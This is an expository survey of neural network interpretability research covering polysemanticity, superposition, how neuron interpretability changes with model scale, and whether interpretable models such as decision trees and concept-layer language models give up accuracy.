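Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. Shi and colleagues give a simple case of polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose two neurons carry one feature each. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the layer still has a dimension for each feature. Rotating them back would make each neuron respond to only one feature again, but no rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions.

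Neurons can also come to share features by chance. The weights are random at the start of training, so each feature happens to match one neuron best. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, points out that with m neurons, two given features match the same neuron best with probability 1/m. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five neurons would be shared on average, even though giving each feature its own neuron would leave 900 unused.

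Training can then make the sharing permanent. The networks in the report had L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the sizes of the activations. This penalty pulls large and small weights towards zero with equal force, while the rest of the training strengthens large weights more than small ones. Eventually each feature keeps only its largest weight. If two features have their largest weights on the same neuron but with opposite signs, the final ReLU can separate them, and both stay on that neuron. Such collisions become rare only when the number of neurons is about the square of the number of features, so enlarging the network is an inefficient way to prevent them.

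A commenter objected that sharing a neuron had no drawback because the training data never contained two features at once, and expected much less sharing if features sometimes coincided. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but agreed that this needed testing. A later paper by Lecomte, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, identifies noise in the neurons as another cause of sharing.

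The case for sparse activation is complicated because L1 regularisation, a common way to encourage it, has had mixed effects on whether features share neurons. An L1 penalty eliminated superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but also raised the loss. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, the penalty helped to preserve cases where features had come to share a neuron by accident.

Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that common measures overlook whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money could be counted as having two meanings, even though it may only detect the word. A neuron may also represent a concept that the researcher doesn't know. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a unit that tracks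 entropy, studied by someone who knows little thermodynamics. The unit becomes more active when a system warms up and when two gases mix, which would look to that person like two unrelated meanings.

### How strong the evidence is in full-size models

Several observations fit the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the simple edges that early layers detect. The essay on polysemanticity cites work on the Pythia language models in which small combinations of polysemantic neurons revealed concepts cleanly. The car detector is more direct evidence because it shows a network mixing features it had already separated, but it is only one case.

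Most of this evidence doesn't rule out the other explanations. For example, small combinations of neurons could also recover features that are merely rotated. Even the coherent patterns people find in single neurons are weak evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the inputs that most activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as the inputs that most activated a trained neuron.

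Directions can overlap because their features tend to occur together, so overlap doesn't prove that a network lacks room. Most of the toy experiments assume that features occur independently, but in real text they don't. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives the example of month names. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and overlap between the directions for these months can reflect this. Such overlap helps a network reconstruct its input.

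According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that superposition probably accounts for a substantial share, and acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in real models. To settle this, researchers would have to show that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. They can count the features in a toy model because they created them, but in a real model they must first estimate what the features are. They often do this with sparse autoencoders, which already assume that activations are sums of a few active features.

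## What measurements show as models grow

Toy models can't settle whether superposition fades or worsens in large networks, so researchers have also compared trained models of different sizes. In these comparisons, "less interpretable" can mean that a typical neuron is harder to describe, that a smaller share of neurons is readable (even if those neurons are as clear as before), or that there is more to read. Larger models always have more to read, so only the first two claims need testing. The share of readable neurons can fall even when a model gains many of them.

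### Scoring descriptions written by a language model

The first large measurement on language models came from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which goes as follows for each neuron:

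1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and select the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some other excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

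A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is 0.87, although the description missed one of the two tokens that activate the neuron.

Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test: they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

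Most scores were low. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models. Taken at face value, the drop in larger models is the most direct evidence that a typical neuron gets harder to describe as models grow.

Some of the difficulty comes from analyzing single neurons. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The comparison is biased in the directions' favor because the search selected them for high scores, but it suggests that a layer can contain describable features that don't appear in its individual neurons.

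Even high-scoring descriptions often failed to match when a neuron was active. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the description. For example, one neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

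The scoring method can easily miss such errors. It used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but five random excerpts will rarely contain that year, so the description will probably get a perfect score.

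Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way the descriptions imply. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the answer to match. They found little or no effect. These neurons therefore don't qualify as features by the standard of Barez and colleagues, who require that changing a feature change the network's behaviour accordingly.

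This criticism applies to one model, so it doesn't refute the finding that scores decline as models grow. A flawed score can still rank models correctly if its flaws affect all of them equally. But the criticism does mean that a score of 0.8 in a small model is weak evidence that people understand the neuron.

### Tests with people and images

Vision models allow a more direct test, because people can see at a glance what a set of images has in common. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new images activates the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models.

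The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the neuron for cats and cars. Participants got about 80% right for every model. Neither model size nor training on 400 million images instead of one million made a practically relevant difference. Participants did slightly worse on newer designs such as ConvNeXt than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

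Zimmermann and colleagues had some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret, since they have more units and might not need to put several features on each. They found no sign of this, or of a steep decline like the one Bills and colleagues found, but their largest model was only 13 times the size of their smallest. The 80% accuracy is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it dropped sharply when they made the task harder by choosing less extreme images.

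Participants can also beat chance on this task without seeing what strongly activates a unit, which makes small differences between models unreliable. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. This should have left participants guessing, but they still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating examples let them rule out the wrong image. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new scores from the original ones reverses that order, leaving about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32.

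To cover more models, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with a program in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). The program measures how similar each new image is to the two sets of examples and estimates the probability that a participant would choose correctly. Its average scores for each model had a correlation of 0.98 with the human averages. New participants also did much better on units the program had rated especially easy than on those it had rated especially hard.

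The researchers applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between models came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in all the models, but some models had a group of units that scored barely above chance.

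One experiment separates the effects of accuracy and size. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through the data, its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass, then slowly declined as its accuracy improved. The number of parameters stayed the same, so it can't explain the decline. Perhaps the network first learned simple, common features and later added more specialised ones to the same units. The untrained network already scored well above chance, so a unit can get a high score without having learned anything meaningful.

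Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. In one, people see examples of a feature and click on the part of a new image where they expect it to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features come from sparse autoencoders, so the results apply to mixtures of neurons, not single neurons. The study compared six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses.

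Of these models, only ViT-S and ViT-B differ mainly in size. Both learned from labelled images, and ViT-B is twice as wide. ViT-B scored 86 on the clicking task and ViT-S scored 80.3, where 50 is chance. Their descriptions fitted the images about equally well. The other four models are about the size of ViT-B but learned from much larger collections of images, without conventional labels. All four scored lower than ViT-B on the clicking task, between 71 and 79.7. In this small sample, the type of training mattered more than size.

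Colin and colleagues also found no significant link between a model's interpretability and its performance. They tested only six models, too few to rule out a link, and the correlation between interpretability and classification accuracy was negative (−0.48). The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a feature's activation was in one part of the image. People's impressions were a poor guide, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

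### How many neurons it takes to detect a feature

Another approach starts from a known feature and looks for the neurons that represent it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses a sparse probe, a simple classifier that has to detect a feature using at most k neurons. If k = 1 is enough to detect a feature such as Python code, a single neuron tracks that feature closely, whereas if the probe needs 50 neurons, the network has spread the feature out.

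Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people, such as occupation. On average, fewer neurons carried each feature in larger models. They call this increasing sparsity, but it differs from sparse activation as measured by L0, the number of neurons active on an input.

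The average combines several patterns. Some features had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others split as models grew, with neurons for more specific features replacing a neuron for a broad one. Many features showed no change, or changes that looked random.

This result and that of Bills and colleagues can both be true, because the two studies chose neurons differently. Bills and colleagues scored neurons regardless of what they did, and GPT-4 could not describe what most of them did. Gurnee and colleagues started with features that people would recognise and looked for the neurons that best matched each one. A larger model can have neurons that match recognisable features better and also many more neurons that no one can interpret.

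A probe can also find a neuron that responds to other features. A neuron that is active on all Python code and on much else would have high recall but low precision for Python. Gurnee and colleagues check for this, but they think current methods can't firmly establish that a neuron has only one meaning. They also found signs that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

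### Neurons that different models share

The most recent results cover larger models and help reconcile the earlier ones. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in independently trained models, on the reasoning that a neuron is more likely to represent something real in the data if separate training runs produce it.

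To find matching neurons, the researchers ran two language models on the same 10 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. For vision, they compared an image generator with a model that analyses images, using 50,000 generated pictures. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. The vision models had up to 5 billion parameters.

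In both domains the number of shared neurons followed a power law:

shared neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

Here c is a constant that depends on the model families, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is below 1, the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the total, so their proportion falls. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as many shared ones. If a hypothetical model with 100,000 neurons had 10,000 shared ones, a model with a million would have about 40,000. The proportion of shared neurons would drop from 10% to about 4%, and the number of other neurons would rise from 90,000 to about 960,000.

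The matching procedure doesn't produce this pattern by itself. Untrained networks had few matches, with no trend by size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' activations came from different inputs, the number of matches fell to between 20 and 100. A looser matching rule found more pairs but gave similar exponents.

The shared neurons also became more selective as both language and vision models grew. In language models, selectivity was higher when a neuron's output weights pointed strongly towards a few tokens rather than weakly towards many. In vision models, it was the proportion of neurons for which GPT-5.4 judged that a single visual feature explained the 20 images that activated the neuron most. Among the other neurons, selectivity stayed near zero in language models and fell in vision models.

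One neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript and has a match in another model. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six languages, and it did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron in the same layer also seemed to respond to JavaScript, judging by its top activations, but it had no match in the other model and scored 0.09, barely better than random selection. This is only one chosen example, but it shows that a neuron in a fairly large model can track one concept closely, and that a neuron's top activations can be misleading.

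In larger Pythia models, the shared neurons responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the difference isn't due to larger models being trained on more code.

#### Why the share might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of superposition. Rank the features by importance, and suppose the importance of feature r is proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. Let s_r be its isolation, meaning how much of the variation in the feature's best neuron comes from that feature, divided by how much comes from everything else. The model assumes that training maximises

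sum of (1/r^β) × log(1 + s_r), with the sum of all s_r at most κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a messy neuron cleaner helps more than polishing one that is already clean. The limit means that a network can't isolate everything.

At the optimum, a little more isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that has any, since otherwise moving some from one feature to another would help. This gives

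s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. In large networks the cut-off grows in proportion to N^(1/β), so the exponent α is 1/β. With β = 2 and κ = 1, r₀ is one more than the square root of N:

| Neurons | Cut-off r₀ | Isolation of feature 10 | Isolation of feature 100 | Isolation of feature 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 101 | 101 | 0.02 | 0 |
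| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 10,019 | 99 | 0.002 |

Increasing the number of neurons a hundredfold isolates only ten times as many features. But features that were already clean become much cleaner, and feature 100 goes from almost completely mixed to almost pure. The features beyond the cut-off remain in superposition. A neuron dominated by a single common feature will behave similarly in two models, but a neuron that mixes features probably won't, because each model can mix them differently.

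This account depends on the assumption that a network has more features to represent than neurons, however large it gets. Elhage and colleagues left open whether this is true. The measured exponents are consistent with the assumption but don't prove it.

#### What the result means for the claim

If shared neurons are roughly the readable ones, then as a network grows, the readable share of its neurons falls and the number left to interpret rises enormously. The shared neurons themselves become easier to read. The others are already a large and growing majority, and in vision models they become harder to read, so the average over all neurons probably falls in those models. This would explain how Bills and colleagues could find declining scores in a broad sample of neurons while Gurnee and colleagues found features concentrated in fewer neurons.

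However, a shared neuron isn't necessarily readable, and a neuron with no match may still have a clear meaning, for instance if the other model spreads the same feature over several neurons. A neuron that responds to something very rare may also be active too few times in 10 million tokens to be matched reliably, and larger models probably have more such neurons. In a test on one pair of models, the set of matches became more stable as the sample grew, but that doesn't show how many rarely active neurons were missed.

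The vision model DINOv3 is an exception, as it showed no clear power law. Its training includes an extra constraint on its internal representations, which Dravid and colleagues suspect changes how neurons organise features. In the tests by Colin and colleagues, DINOv3 was also among the more interpretable of the four models trained without conventional labels. Both results suggest that the effect of size depends on how a model is trained.

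### Confounds

The decline that Bills and colleagues found may partly reflect the limits of GPT-4. They used it to explain neurons in models of every size, so scores would fall if larger models represented subtler things, even if each neuron had one clear meaning. OpenAI reports that better explainer models got higher scores and that GPT-4 still explained neurons less well than people did.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains a small added component that lets a model describe its own activations in words, so the explainer grows along with the model. Across Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models were better at identifying the topic that the activations represented. Their ability to describe the same topics when asked directly improved more slowly and levelled off at an intermediate size, so greater knowledge of the topics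 doesn't fully explain the gain. But these activations were patterns across whole layers, selected because they stood for a known topic. The result doesn't mean that an arbitrary neuron in the 72-billion-parameter model is easy to describe.

Depth is another confound, because larger models usually have more layers. OpenAI suggests that later layers are harder to explain and that this may be why the method works poorly on larger models. If so, comparing layers at similar depths might show a smaller decline. In vision models, by contrast, the automated scores of Zimmermann and colleagues mostly rise with depth, apart from a dip near the start and a drop at the end. Depth is less likely to explain the power law for shared neurons, which Dravid and colleagues found at many depths in models of all sizes.

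Width may have the opposite effect. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the wider layers of a vision model tended to be more interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports the same for ordinary language models of different widths. It scores neurons by how accurately a description predicts whether a neuron is active, where 0.5 is chance. The average over 100 neurons was 0.565 for the narrowest model, 0.605 for one four times as wide and 0.667 for one 32 times as wide. These gains are modest, and even the widest model's score is much closer to chance than to a perfect score. "Larger" may therefore be too crude a category, since adding layers, neurons per layer or training data could each have a different effect.

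Most of these measurements also rely on a neuron's strongest activations. Bills and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the top 20 excerpts, and the vision studies used images at the extremes of activation. In the toy models, a neuron's strongest activations often hid its weaker features. If this happens more in larger models, these measures would understate any decline in interpretability. When Dravid and colleagues increased the number of images they showed GPT-5.4 per neuron from 2 to 50, it classified fewer neurons as having a single meaning, but the gap between shared and other neurons stayed about the same. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute percentages.

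A model's design can matter too. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by changing the activation function, although in *Softmax Linear Units* the benefit of a similar change was weaker at 50 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), measures of interpretability improved with more computing power, but those models were designed to be interpretable.

### Does interpretability recover in more capable models?

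Chris Olah, lead author on *Zoom In*, has conjectured that interpretability first falls and then recovers as models become more capable, according to Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay on Olah's views. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity to learn better ones. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like those people use. Well beyond human ability, those concepts may become alien, and interpretability would fall again.

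If this is right, a decline over one range of sizes is weak evidence of what happens in the next. The evidence is mixed. The shared neurons that Dravid and colleagues studied become more clearly defined with size, as do many of the features that Gurnee and colleagues probed, and both results fit the recovery. Neurons that aren't shared don't recover. In vision models the trend even seems to be the opposite, since GoogLeNet has the highest automated interpretability score and more accurate models tend to score lower. The ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues followed during training became easier to interpret at first, then harder.

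Colin and colleagues find that the features of newer vision models spread over larger parts of the image, which gives people fewer clues about what the features represent. This is a possible reason the models are harder to interpret, and a simpler one than the paper's speculation that they owe some of their ability to "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Such features would match the alien concepts in Olah's conjecture, and one could argue from them that vision models have already passed the peak it describes.

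The conjecture is also about concepts, while most of the measurements are about neurons. A model with crisp concepts could store them in superposition, which would make its neurons look confused. Testing the conjecture properly would require extracting comparable features from models with a wide range of ability. The language models that Dravid and colleagues studied date from 2019 to 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the part of the curve most relevant to current systems is still unmeasured.

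## Whether interpretable models give up accuracy

Among the vision models that Zimmermann and colleagues scored, the more accurate ones tended to have less interpretable units. The developers of those models were mostly pursuing accuracy, so the correlation is only weak evidence that someone who wanted both would have to give up one for the other.

The trade-off can be described as a frontier, which gives the accuracy of the best model within each limit on some measure of interpretability, such as the number of rules. A stricter limit can't raise this accuracy, because every model with at most five rules also has at most a thousand. The dispute is therefore about how steep the frontier is, for instance whether going from a thousand rules to five lowers accuracy by ten percentage points or almost not at all.

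A single interpretable model gives only a lower bound on the accuracy that interpretable models can reach. If some method produces a five-rule model with 85% accuracy, the best five-rule model is at least that accurate, but another method might find one that reaches 95%. To show that interpretability reduces accuracy, one has to show that no better interpretable model exists, or at least that a thorough search failed to find one.

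### Breiman's trees and forests

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Most assumed that a simple formula, such as a linear regression, had generated their data. A small minority, including Breiman, treated the process that generated the data as unknown and judged models by how well they predicted new cases. Breiman thought accuracy and simplicity conflicted, and called this the Occam dilemma.

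The main evidence came from decision trees. Breiman gave them an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. On one occasion Breiman explained a large tree about delays in criminal cases to a group of Colorado judges, one of whom immediately recognised a slow district in it. A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees, with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. These are some of the error rates on new cases:

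| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman recommended choosing the more accurate model first and then trying to understand it. But the single trees in the table all came from one algorithm, CART, which Breiman helped develop in 1984. CART builds a tree one split at a time and prunes it by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree overall. The table therefore shows that forests beat CART's trees, but not that they beat every possible tree of the same size.

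### Rudin's reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of previous arrests. Rudin criticized a widely known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

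To find the frontier instead of a point below it, Rudin proposes searching for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the price of each additional rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. An algorithm called CORELS solves this problem for short lists of if-then rules. It rules out large groups of lists without testing each one, so it can prove that no other list scores better. This guarantee covers the training data, not new cases.

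Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the two sides mean different things by "simple". Breiman seems to have had linear models and CART trees in mind, while Rudin also includes generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. In such a model, the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, whereas in a linear model it has to change by the same amount every year. People can still read the curves one at a time, so including these models gives up little interpretability and may gain a lot of accuracy.

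#### Many equally good models

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from one of Breiman's own observations, that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear model, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on new cases. He took this as a warning against treating any one model as a description of nature.

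Rudin concludes that if a dataset allows a large and varied set of accurate models, at least one of them is probably interpretable. Suppose the set contains a complicated curve and every curve close to it. If simple curves can approximate complicated ones well enough, the set also contains a simple curve. Rudin argues that noise makes an accurate, interpretable model more likely. When outcomes are partly random, flexible models fit random quirks in the training data and do worse on new cases. This leads analysts towards simpler kinds of model, within which a larger share of models perform about equally well.

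The argument suggests that an accurate simple model is likely to exist, but doesn't guarantee it. Breiman's 32 solutions were all neural networks, and a large set of accurate models could consist entirely of complicated ones.

#### Evidence from tables of data

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses over 130 factors. CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions for both models. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a simple model can match a secret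 one, but not that it can match a complex one.

Credit scoring is a better test. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman's paper with an example that Rudin retells. His interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on new cases, and nothing he added to the scorecard improved the result. Breiman considered this an exception. Entrants in a 2018 competition on credit data from FICO, as Fair Isaac is now called, had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model she had helped build won one of the prizes.

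Interpretability can improve accuracy if analysts use it to correct the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin and colleagues tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped them find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. A frontier between accuracy and interpretability on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit.

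Many of these examples come from Rudin's own projects, but Hoadley found the same thing independently. Breiman's diabetes result also fits. The forest still misclassifies 24% of cases, which suggests a lot of noise, and a single tree is only about one percentage point worse. The glass data fit less well, since the forest's error is nearly as high but the tree is eight points worse. A better search might have found a better tree for the glass data.

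On noisy tabular data, models that a person can read often seem to give up little accuracy, and their main drawback is the effort needed to build them. Finding the best short model is a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what counts as interpretable. Rudin thinks this effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, and also suggested requiring organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would make the size of any trade-off public.

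### Images and language

Rudin accepts that the argument doesn't extend to image recognition and language, where very complex neural networks dominate, and attributes their dominance to a lack of noise. A photograph that contains a chair, for example, always contains a chair. With less noise, fewer models may be about equally good, so there is less reason to expect a simple one among them.

Even so, Rudin reports that some interpretability is possible for images without losing accuracy. Chen, Li and others added a layer to the end of an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. For example, it might match a bird's head and throat to those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. A weighted sum of these similarities determines the answer, so the explanation is part of the calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the same networks without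 the added layer, although harder to train. But a deep network still computes the similarities, and the explanation doesn't show why it rates two throats as similar.

Language doesn't fit Rudin's distinction neatly. Predicting the next word is a noisy task, because the preceding text rarely determines it, yet large networks do it much better than small ones. Noise alone evidently doesn't ensure that a simple model will be good enough. Researchers therefore have to train interpretable language models to find out whether they are less accurate, and for a long time there was little direct evidence at large scale.

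### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs ran such a test in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It added a concept layer between a transformer and its output layer. To get a list of concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages of text, grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts, and had a language model name each one. In a small study of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of each concept. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

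The concept layer splits the transformer's last representation, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Each concept has its own direction. The active named concepts add up to k, and about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns by itself, add up to u. The remainder r is whatever k and u leave over. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each next token is also a sum of three parts, and one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a time, so the L0 of the concept layer is at most 160 out of about 135,000.

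Since r is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h, so the concept layer doesn't restrict what the model can predict when it is in use. The pressure to use the concepts comes from training, where extra loss terms pushed the model to detect the right named concepts and to use the unnamed ones to rebuild what the named ones left out. Training also randomly dropped the remainder, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the model would rely on it less.

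#### The cost across model sizes

Guide Labs compared four families of models over three orders of magnitude of compute: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models that fill in hidden tokens, and a version of each with the concept layer. For each family, it fitted a power law, loss ∝ C^a, to the estimated lowest loss reachable with compute C. Adding the concept layer changed a from −0.060 to −0.070 in the next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the diffusion models. The company describes these shifts as a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty.

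With a thousand times more compute, those exponents imply that the loss falls by 34% in ordinary next-token models and by 38% in those with the concept layer. For diffusion models, the figures are 31% and 39%. Guide Labs suggests that the loss falls faster with the concept layer because the layer handicaps small models more than large ones. Every model has the same list of concepts, so the layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which have around 10 million, but only 4% at 8 billion.

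A separate fit gives another reason not to extrapolate far. It estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For next-token models, this estimate drops from 1.86 to 1.19 when the concept layer is added, with a wide margin of error, even though the remaining loss should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, which a concept layer can't change. The results are good evidence that the accuracy gap didn't grow over the range tested, but they don't establish how large it would be in much larger models.

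#### Steerling against its peers

Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, is the largest model Guide Labs trained this way. Each of the models it was compared with used between 2 and 16 times as much compute. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after training the models to follow instructions, with seven benchmarks in the first column and six partly different ones in the second:

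| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scores about 6 points below the average of the other models, or roughly 10% in relative terms. Afterwards it scores about 12 points below, or 26%. The company's headline figure of 10% comes from the comparison before instruction training, which is more favourable to Steerling.

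Neither gap isolates the concept layer's effect on accuracy, because the models also differ in compute, data and design. Guide Labs traced some of Steerling's weaknesses to its own mistakes, such as hiding too many tokens late in training and including too little mathematics and code. Just as CART's poor results don't rule out more accurate decision trees, Steerling's scores don't rule out better results from a better-trained model with the same concept layer. Measuring the layer's effect at this size would require comparing Steerling with an otherwise identical model that lacks it.

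One comparison comes close to this for a narrower property, whether the model's concepts can be used as controls. Guide Labs trained the model to respond when someone adds a concept's direction to its activations. Two training runs that differed only in this step had almost the same benchmark scores, and the model trained with it wrote better text about the chosen concepts. This kind of control seems to have reduced accuracy very little.

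### How much the concepts explain

Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improved with compute on four measures it chose: how well the model detects named concepts, how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much of each prediction comes from concepts rather than the remainder, and whether the tokens a concept promotes match its name. Training directly targets the first two and pushes the remainder towards zero, so improvement on the first three mostly means that larger models got better at what they were trained to do. The fourth is more informative because nothing in the main training rewards it directly. A language model acting as judge gave Steerling 3.77 out of 5 on it. None of the four measures shows whether people can use the concepts to predict what the model will do.

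After the main training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to Steerling's predictions. The other 12.4% came from the remainder, which bypasses the concept layer. But the 87.6% includes unnamed concepts, so the share that bypasses the named ones is larger than 12.4%. How much larger can't be determined from this measure, which would still be 87.6% if named concepts contributed 10 points to a token's score, unnamed ones 77.6 and the remainder 12.4. The measure also leaves out signs, so two contributions that cancel each other out both count as explanation.

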